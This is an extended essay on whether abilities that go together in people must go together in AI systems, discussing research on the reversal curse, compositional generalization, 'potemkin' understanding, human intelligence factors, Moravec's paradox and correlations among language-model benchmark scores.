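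The best-known failure of this general kind in language models is the "reversal curse". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and wrote 30 versions of each. For 30 of the facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on these sentences, then asked it for the description given the name and for the name given the description.

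| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After being trained on sentences that put the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when given the description. Larger versions did no better than small ones, and adding other facts in both orders did not help.

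Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is probably partly because far more text mentions Tom Cruise first and then his mother than the other way round.

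The reversal curse refutes the assumption that whatever has learned a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. It doesn't show that language models lack systematicity, because Fodor and Pylyshyn were talking about which thoughts a mind can have, not which facts it can remember. GPT-4 can understand a sentence that begins with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and Berglund and colleagues point out that it can also reverse a fact that is in its prompt. People can't fully recall everything they learn in both directions either. Most of us find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as the drop from 96.7% to 0.1%.

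"A is B" is also an imprecise description of what the models fail to reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid statement. For example, knowing that Socrates is a philosopher doesn't determine which philosopher to name when asked for one. A fair test has to use the inverse of the relation. If A is the mother of B and B is a boy, the inverse is "B is the son of A."

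Most of the evidence suggests that the reversal failure comes from how models are trained. GPT-3 and Llama learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, so a sentence that mentions A before B trains them to produce B from A, but not A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and can use the words on both sides. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on facts in both orders, and the difference between the two directions almost vanished.

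However, a model that gets both directions right may not have a single idea of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to fill in blanks could answer reversed questions, but their internal representations of "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A" were far apart. The models seem to have stored the fact as two separate entries. Fodor and Pylyshyn warned about this kind of list, which contains every sentence but has nothing to explain why each one is there.

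*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) still counts the reversal curse among the well-replicated failures of the most advanced models. It has become milder in practice. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts each had stored, and 12 recalled them less well in reverse. GPT-5 scored 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and written reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. But real facts often appear in training data in both orders, so these figures don't show whether GPT-5 could reverse a fact it had seen in only one.

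With multiple-choice questions, reversed facts were no harder than the others for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, a model asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, could also answer by checking where each band first played, which would require the link only in its original direction.

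### A network trained to be systematic

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They invented small languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others are instructions for arranging them. In one language, "dax" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "show the preceding disc three times", so "dax blicket" means three red discs. They trained a network on many of these languages, each with different meanings for the words. To test it, they gave it a few examples from a new language and a phrase to interpret. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, so the network had to combine it with the instructions for the first time. People given a similar task were right about 80% of the time, the best network did at least as well, and GPT-4 scored 58%.

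Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the same kind of language and the same examples but generated 100 new phrases. The network interpreted 51 of them correctly no matter which words stood for which colours. It never got 25 of them right, and for the other 24 the result depended on how words were matched to colours.

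A small change to a phrase could make the network fail. In English, one phrase it often got wrong would be "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that appears only on its own in the examples. "Red surround blue" gives red, blue, red. "Blue thrice" gives three blues, and "after" puts whatever follows it first, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the possible assignments of words to colours, or 70% counting an answer that fits another reading of the phrase. When the colour that appeared only on its own was yellow, the network was right 16% of the time. Yet it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure.

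The network also failed to learn rules just outside its training. It was trained on instructions that produce two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times or to produce just one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any rules that produce four discs, it could not reliably repeat a disc four times, though it could handle other numbers.

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has tested people on these new phrases. People would surely make mistakes on some of them, but it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a disc three or five times but not four. The network is also small and built for one task, so we can learn little from its failures about current language models, and GPT-4's 58% is several generations out of date.

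Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, and a network that passed every test might still not provide one. That is a fair point about what a theory of the mind should do, but whether one ability requires another depends on what a system can and can't do. On that question, the network's failures count against Lake and Baroni and also against the strongest form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim, that no mind could understand one sentence and be baffled by its rearrangement. The network behaves very much like such a mind, although Fodor and Pylyshyn would no doubt reply that it doesn't have a mind and never understood either sentence.

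### Explaining and using

A student who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one, which is why teachers ask for definitions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong. If a language model can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person does, its correct definition may not be evidence that it can write one. They call this illusion of understanding "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

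Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined these correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models apply the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example. When they had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The researchers report this as a 55% failure rate because they doubled it so that pure guessing would score 100%.

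The models also gave inconsistent answers. When GPT-4o was asked to write an example of a concept and then asked, in a new conversation, whether what it had written was an example of that concept, it contradicted itself in 32% of cases. The rate was under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

The study's main claim is that people don't fail in this way, so its lack of a comparison with people is a serious gap. Students often memorise a definition for an exam and then can't use it. Some of the answers were also open to dispute. To test psychological biases, the researchers used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled the posts. Other failures may come from the way models take in text. A model that reads words in chunks instead of hearing them is at a particular disadvantage with rhymes and syllables,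 and a deaf person who could define a rhyme perfectly might have the same trouble.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with the models of 2026, which would probably do much better, but smaller models still show a similar problem. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on problems about where competing sellers should locate. In 135 judgments, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right answer 37 times but acted correctly only once. The newer GPT-5-mini stated it 36 times and acted correctly 20 times. Stating the answer clearly did not guarantee that the models used it, though the problems were hard for them and they did not know the answer most of the time.

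People commonly do things that they can't explain. Most can ride a bicycle, but few can explain how they stay upright, and native speakers follow grammar rules that they couldn't state. Queen, the chess model, also plays better than it explains. Using knowledge therefore doesn't require being able to explain it, and at least in machines, the reverse is also true. A teacher who tests understanding by asking for a definition assumes that students usually learn to explain an idea and to use it together.

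### Routes and orbits

Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, has led two experiments on whether accurate prediction requires an accurate picture of the underlying system. In 2024 his group trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. The networks learned to give directions for new journeys, and nearly every turn they proposed was legal.

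The group then reconstructed the map that the networks' directions implied. It included streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. Because of these errors, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 67% when the group forced detours on about 1% of the turns. A network trained on random wanderings instead of efficient journeys handled detours much better, presumably because its training data included more wrong turns and recoveries from them. Most taxi drivers can get around a closed street, even though people's mental maps of cities are also distorted.

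In a similar experiment in 2025, Vafa's group trained a network on the orbits in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions extremely well. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them, they trained it a little further to predict forces, but it did so badly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a complicated formula of nested sines, which changed with the sample of solar systems. They also gave some forces to o3 and two other large language models of the time and asked for the rest. The formulas that fitted those answers were wrong too, although all three models could certainly have reproduced Newton's law if asked for it.

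The network's training included no forces until the last stage, so the test may have been too indirect to find what it had learned. A network could represent gravity in a form that a little extra training doesn't bring out. But there was never a good reason to think that predicting orbits requires knowing Newton's law. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and used this to predict that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631. Pierre Gassendi watched it happen from Paris, 56 years before Newton published his law.

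## Why people expect abilities to come together

People expect abilities to come together in machines partly because they come together in people. Anyone who expected a network that predicts orbits to know Newton's law, for example, was probably thinking of how a physicist would predict orbits. It is also hard to imagine doing a familiar task in an unfamiliar way, and at school the hard subjects build on the easy ones. These are good reasons to expect abilities to come together in other people, but they are much weaker for machines.

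### From people to machines

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject or test tended to do well in the others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists have found the same pattern ever since. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a general factor, usually written *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that values of *g* from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that some evidence points to a general factor in mice.

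Spearman's own explanation was that a single quantity, which he called mental energy, affects performance on every test. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare the tests in this explanation to thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because they all respond to the temperature. They object mainly that after a century of research, nobody agrees on what the quantity is. Candidates include brain size, speed of processing and working memory.

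Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that test scores correlate because any two tests use some of the same basic processes. Suppose there are only three processes: memory, spotting patterns and knowing words. Each person has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the others. An arithmetic test uses memory and patterns, an analogies test uses patterns and words, and a reading test uses words and memory. On each test, a person scores one point for every process they have that the test uses.

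| Processes the person has | Arithmetic | Analogies | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| memory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| patterns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| words | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| memory, patterns | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| memory, words | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| patterns, words | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The eight kinds of people are equally common. Every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and a general factor accounts for two thirds of the variation, which is more than in real people. Yet no process contributes to all three tests, and having one process makes a person no more likely to have another. In general, if the processes are independent and equally important, the correlation between two tests is *s* / √(*mn*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of processes each test uses and *s* is the number they share. Here that is 1 / √(2 × 2), or 0.5.

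Critics of Thomson's explanation point to tests that don't fit it. Some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although they should use few processes. Repeating a list of digits forwards must have a lot in common with repeating it backwards, but scores on the two are often only modestly correlated. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how well these findings hold up.

A more recent explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. A child who knows more words can follow more arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In the model that van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, each ability has a limit that it would reach by itself, and help from the others pushes it higher. With only two abilities, growth stops when

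*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *cx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *cx*₁

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the levels of the abilities, *K*₁ and *K*₂ are their separate limits, and *c* is how much each helps the other. If *c* is 0.2, a child with limits of 10 and 5 ends up at about 11.5 and 7.3. If the two limits vary independently from child to child, and by the same amount, the final levels still correlate at 2*c* / (1 + *c*²), or about 0.38.

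There is some direct evidence for mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this result, unlike the theory of a single common cause, but the researchers did not compare it with Thomson's explanation.

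The correlations alone can't distinguish between the three explanations. According to *Measuring mental capacity*, Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, and van der Maas and colleagues point out that a simple version of mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor. All three may be partly right.

None of these explanations, even if correct, implies that one ability requires another in a different kind of system. People's scores may correlate because some brains are faster, but a pocket calculator can multiply without being good at anything else.

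Shared processes can make one ability look like a prerequisite for another. In the table, everyone with full marks in arithmetic and analogies also has full marks in reading. A psychologist could test these people for years without finding an exception. But a machine that did arithmetic with a circuit and looked up analogies in a stored list could get full marks in both without being able to read a paragraph.

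In mutualism, abilities help each other grow, but one doesn't require another. If *x*₂ is zero in the equations above, *x*₁ still reaches *K*₁. With help from the second ability, a child reaches a higher level in the first.

Correlations can also miss real prerequisites, because they depend on differences between people. In a class where every pupil can count, the ability to count correlates with nothing, even if all the pupils use it to do their sums. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly argue that we can know that practice explains why some people play chess better than others and still know almost nothing about how anyone plays.

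### From one method to every method

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins described functional analysis, which explains how a system does something complicated by breaking the task into simpler things the system can do and showing how doing them in the right order accomplishes the task. One of his examples was an assembly line, where each worker has a single simple job. The analysis explains how that factory makes its product, but another factory could make the same product by dividing the work differently, and need workers with different skills.

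Mental tasks are similar. Here are three ways to multiply 38 by 42 on paper:

| Method | Working | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | 76 + 1,520 = 1,596 | times tables, place value, addition |
| Halving and doubling | 84 + 168 + 1,344 = 1,596 | halving, doubling, addition |
| Quarter squares | 1,600 − 4 = 1,596 | addition, subtraction, a printed table |

In the second method, the person halves 38 repeatedly, ignoring remainders, to get 19, 9, 4, 2 and 1. She doubles 42 the same number of times to get 84, 168, 336, 672 and 1,344. She then adds the doubled numbers that correspond to odd numbers in the first list. In the third method, she adds 38 and 42 to get 80 and subtracts 38 from 42 to get 4. She looks up a quarter of the square of each result and subtracts the smaller from the larger. People used printed tables of quarter squares for this in the nineteenth century.

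The other two methods don't require knowing the times tables by heart, but someone who had only seen long multiplication might well think that any method for multiplying large numbers would. Addition isn't required either, though it may seem to be because all three methods use it. A patient person could draw 38 rows of 42 dots and count them. Each new method can shorten the list of things that every known method needs.

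Philosophers call a state or capacity multiply realisable if different systems can have it in physically different ways. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in the 1960s with an argument about pain. An octopus can presumably feel pain, but its brain is very different from ours, so pain can't be a particular physical state of the human brain. Putnam thought people and octopuses could share the way their inner states are organised, even if the states were physically different.

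Putnam's point alone is not enough to show that prerequisites differ, because two computers made of different materials can run the same program, taking the same steps and needing the same abilities. Prerequisites can differ only if the steps do. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro later drew a similar distinction with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull out a cork in the same way, but a waiter's corkscrew and a winged one do it differently. Deep Blue and a grandmaster likewise choose their chess moves in different ways.

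Hearst and Hofstadter started from a good account of the abilities chess masters use to choose moves, and Karpathy from a good account of the abilities he used to understand a joke. Their mistake was to assume that anything doing the same task would need the same abilities.

Arguing from known methods is sometimes reasonable, because a demanding standard can rule out most of the alternatives. Counting dots works for multiplying 38 by 42, but multiplying two ten-digit numbers could require 10^20 dots, which would take about three million years to count at a million dots a second. People who thought that only a master's method could beat a master were in effect assuming that this standard ruled out every other method, but they had no similar argument to show that it did.

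### From difficulty to order

Pupils learn to count, then to add, and some eventually learn calculus. Almost anyone who can do calculus can add, so people naturally think that hard abilities require easy ones. On this view, a machine that can do something most people find hard must also be able to do what everyone finds easy.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford found this out in the early 1970s, when they attached cameras and arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick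 up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves because robots were still very bad at finding and moving the pieces.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are not yet very good at it. If this is right, how hard a task feels is better evidence about our brains than about the task. Recognising a face in a crowd, for example, takes an enormous amount of processing that we don't notice.

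*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) states a modest form of the paradox, in which a task's difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to its difficulty for AI systems. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

Others state the paradox as a rule that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has ever tested this rule, and that it seems true only because of the tasks people choose as examples. His own examples fill all four boxes:

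| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | playing tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is | playing soccer |
| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or tasks that are hard for both, such as reading undeciphered scripts, where there is almost no progress to report. They discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, or the reverse. Suppose there were 25 tasks of each of these four kinds. We couldn't predict whether a task was hard for machines from whether it was hard for people. But if we counted only the tasks researchers discuss, whatever was hard for one would always seem to be easy for the other.

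Narayanan also points out that people can't use the rule to predict breakthroughs. Recognising objects was a standard example of a hard task for machines until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at it. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book.

Narayanan is right that we would need a fair sample of tasks to show that the two kinds of difficulty are inversely related. But a single counterexample, however we found it, is enough to refute the idea that hard abilities require easy ones. The chess computers of 1991 are one, since they could play at grandmaster level without being able to pick up a chess piece.

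Narayanan doubts the evolutionary story. He suggests that reasoning may build on the older parts of the brain, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only on small problems with complete rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning in law or medicine also takes common sense, which people find easy. So some hard abilities may well need some easy ones, but we would have to show this for each pair. The easy abilities don't necessarily come together either. A language model may accurately describe what happens when someone drops a cup, but it can't pick one up without a robot attached.

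### How people judge language models

People rely on expectations like these when they decide what to trust a machine with. Nobody can try a language model on every question, so users try a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in these guesses the human generalization function. The function takes a question and a model's answer, and gives a person's estimate of the chance that the model will answer another question correctly.

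Researchers used an online survey to measure how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about its answer to another. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change them and used more of those. They collected 18,972 responses.

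People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned from the survey to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it picked out the one that did about 81% of the time. A predictor that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time, and GPT-4, given ten examples, 64%.

BERT's predictions also suggest how people reason. A wrong answer to a chemistry question is likely to change whether they think a model can answer one about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy doesn't affect what they think of its arithmetic. In another example, a right answer to a basic question about colour does little to change what people expect on a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer is more likely to change it. This fits the idea that hard abilities require easy ones. But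 the survey didn't ask what people would conclude about another person from the same answers, so it can't show that they were judging the model as they would judge a person.

A more capable model can get a larger share of questions wrong if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. If users recognize the first model's limits and ask it 100 arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If they assume that the second can do all three subjects and ask it 100 questions on each, it gets a third of them wrong.

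To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. If a person gives a model a probability *b* of being right, the score is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. A larger α means that mistakes are more costly, and it corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α / (1 + α) sure of the answer. The researchers scaled the scores so that they fall between 0 and 1. These are the results for five of the models:

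| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight when mistakes carried a small penalty and the worst when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the differences in the last column are very small, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the exact order may be partly due to chance.

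The last column supports the safer conclusion that people would be no better at guessing where GPT-4 makes mistakes than where Alpaca does, although GPT-4 made far fewer. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model when it is wrong. For both models, the scores imply that people would be a little over 60% confident, on average, that the model would correctly answer the questions it gets wrong.

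Some of the misleading pairs look like the dissociations in the previous section. The large Llama-2 model calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong. These models are several generations old. People have since had more practice with language models, and they may judge them better after a long conversation than they did from a single answer.

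### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that many of these mistakes come from ranking all intelligent things on one line, with narrow programs at the bottom, people somewhere above them and superintelligent machines at the top. In an earlier talk, summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised the assumption that human intelligence lies on a continuum with a chess computer's.

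Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count. Someone could invent weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but other equally reasonable weights would give a very different answer. Using people as the standard doesn't help, because people are also good at some things and bad at others. They learn languages easily, for example, but have very small working memories.

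Some writers call an intelligence "strange" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours, and they expect AI systems to remain strange. For example, in 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. An ordinary human player would probably have noticed the threat, yet the program could beat any professional who played normally.

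Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. They point out that optical illusions fool people, but nobody takes this as proof that people are stupid. A high score on an intelligence test also doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

The choice of weights for combining test scores may not matter much. Suppose we rank systems by their average score on five tests, and somebody else ranks them by their average on five different tests. If every pair of the ten tests correlates at 0.1, the two averages correlate at only 0.36, and the rankings will often disagree. If every pair correlates at 0.8, the averages correlate at 0.95, and it makes little difference whose tests we use. So whether a single ranking is arbitrary depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated, and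 language models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. No weights are needed when one system can do everything another can and more, because it ranks higher however we weight the abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly allow for this, since they say a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. But their advice never to generalise from a single ability to a system's overall abilities is too strong, because a good score on one test can be evidence about others, at least for systems like those already tested. It is weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has thought to test. The program that Pelrine beat would have been near the top of any ranking of Go players, but nobody could have told from its rank that it could overlook a surrounded group.

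## Whether the abilities of AI models rise together

Chess programs, translation systems and pronoun tests show that a machine can have one ability without another that goes with it in people. Even so, a language model that does better than another at mathematics will probably do better at coding and general knowledge too.

### One number for many tests

Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores out of 100. The last column is explained below.

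| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Clock reading | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 4 | −1.82 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 8 | −1.27 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 16 | 1.27 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 12 | 1.82 |

Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both of the other tests, and coding correlates at 0.6 with clock reading.

Principal component analysis replaces the three scores with a single number that preserves as much of the difference between the models as possible. The researcher first rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here the best weights are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the other tests, which give the sums in the last column. These sums are the first principal component. Their variance is 2.47, out of a total of 3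 for the three rescaled tests, so the component accounts for 82% of the variation. Factor analysis is a similar method that sets aside variation unique to a single test.

If every pair of *K* tests correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K* of the variation. At a correlation of 0.6, that is 68% for five tests but 61% for 27. A high percentage from a few tests is therefore weaker evidence that abilities rise together than the same percentage from many tests.

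### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models (GPT-3 and its contemporaries) on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. Burnell's group interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (accuracy at predicting the next word).

Larger studies found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared the scores of 591 models from a public website on 12 tests. Krakauer reports that its general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Both figures are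 above the 40% to 60% typical in people.

The three factors conflict with these results less than they seem to. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single component would account for at least 58% of the variation in the same data. The three factors also correlated with one another, with coefficients from 0.22 to 0.51. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their model fitted the data rather poorly, which is to be expected when there are barely more models than tasks.

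Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same subject area and 0.68 for two in different areas. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that is ahead of another on one mathematics test will also be ahead on a second about 80% of the time, and ahead on a coding test about 75% of the time. Whether two tests cover the same subject therefore makes surprisingly little difference to how closely their rankings agree. But some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough estimates.

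### Why the scores rise together

None of these figures shows that one ability requires another. In the invented table, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, but model A is better than model B at coding and worse at mathematics. The models' scores could rise together for several other reasons.

One reason benchmark scores correlate is that later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order. Krakauer estimated that release date accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even if the two benchmarks had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.58 (the square root of 0.47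 × 0.72).

Krakauer then removed the time trend. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive. So release dates explain a good deal of the correlation, but not most of it.

Size probably explains much of the rest. When a developer releases a small model and a very large one in the same month, the large one is usually better at most things. In Burnell's sample, a model's size (on a logarithmic scale) correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. When he built a statistical model of the scores that treated size separately, the dominant factor disappeared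 and the model fitted the data better. It also predicted scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to more accurately than a rival method.

The correlation is still real, since making a network larger improves it at many tasks. But size is a common cause of these abilities, just as following the news helps students name both judges and the vice president. A common cause doesn't make either ability a prerequisite for the other.

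Developers also train for many tests at once. When Google released Gemini 3, it published the model's results on nineteen benchmarks, and other companies publish similar tables. Publishing these results gives companies good reason to work on every benchmark they report.

Finally, the tests resemble one another. Most of the benchmarks in these studies consist of written questions with answers that a program can check. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many of them measure the same thing. Scores on less similar tests can be almost unrelated. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between writing short programs and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04, although few models had taken both tests.

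The models in these studies also resemble one another. All are language models, and most have a similar design and were trained on much the same text. None of the studies included specialized programs such as the chess program Stockfish, which would get full marks for chess and zero for every other subject. A sample with many such programs would have a much weaker general factor.

### One ability or many

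Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce very similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many independent abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities and the scores rise together anyway.

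A pupil's marks could improve in every subject because she has started sleeping properly, or because her parents have hired a tutor for each one. Her school report would look the same either way. Only a test in a subject she had not been tutored in would show the difference.

In AI, abilities have sometimes seemed to rise separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. But large language models trained on ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at one language task after another, without separate training for each.

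Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to its own collection of benchmark scores to look for separate abilities. The first component accounted for about half the variation and had a positive weight for every benchmark listed. The second was only just larger than chance would produce. Its weights were positive for tests of computer use and office work, and negative for tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

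Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that carry out long tasks by themselves. This made its models very good at such work without making them equally good at advanced mathematics, as we would expect in the contingent world. This is weak evidence, as Epoch AI says, because the component was borderline and the analysis filled in missing scores by borrowing from similar models. Better evidence may be that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be wasteful if one kind of training improved everything. But this specialised training might still help with other tasks.

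In Burnell's study, models that had received further training to follow instructions also tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). This suggests more than one ability, because the same training could not raise one score and lower the other if both depended on a single ability. However, the 29 models differed in many other ways, so the training may not have caused both differences.

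On the other side, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than its earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it was never explicitly trained. According to the company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, it also outperformed most systems built specifically for robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If this is true, the improvement came from training for something else. But this is the company's own account, and the word "explicitly" means the model may have been trained on closely related tasks.

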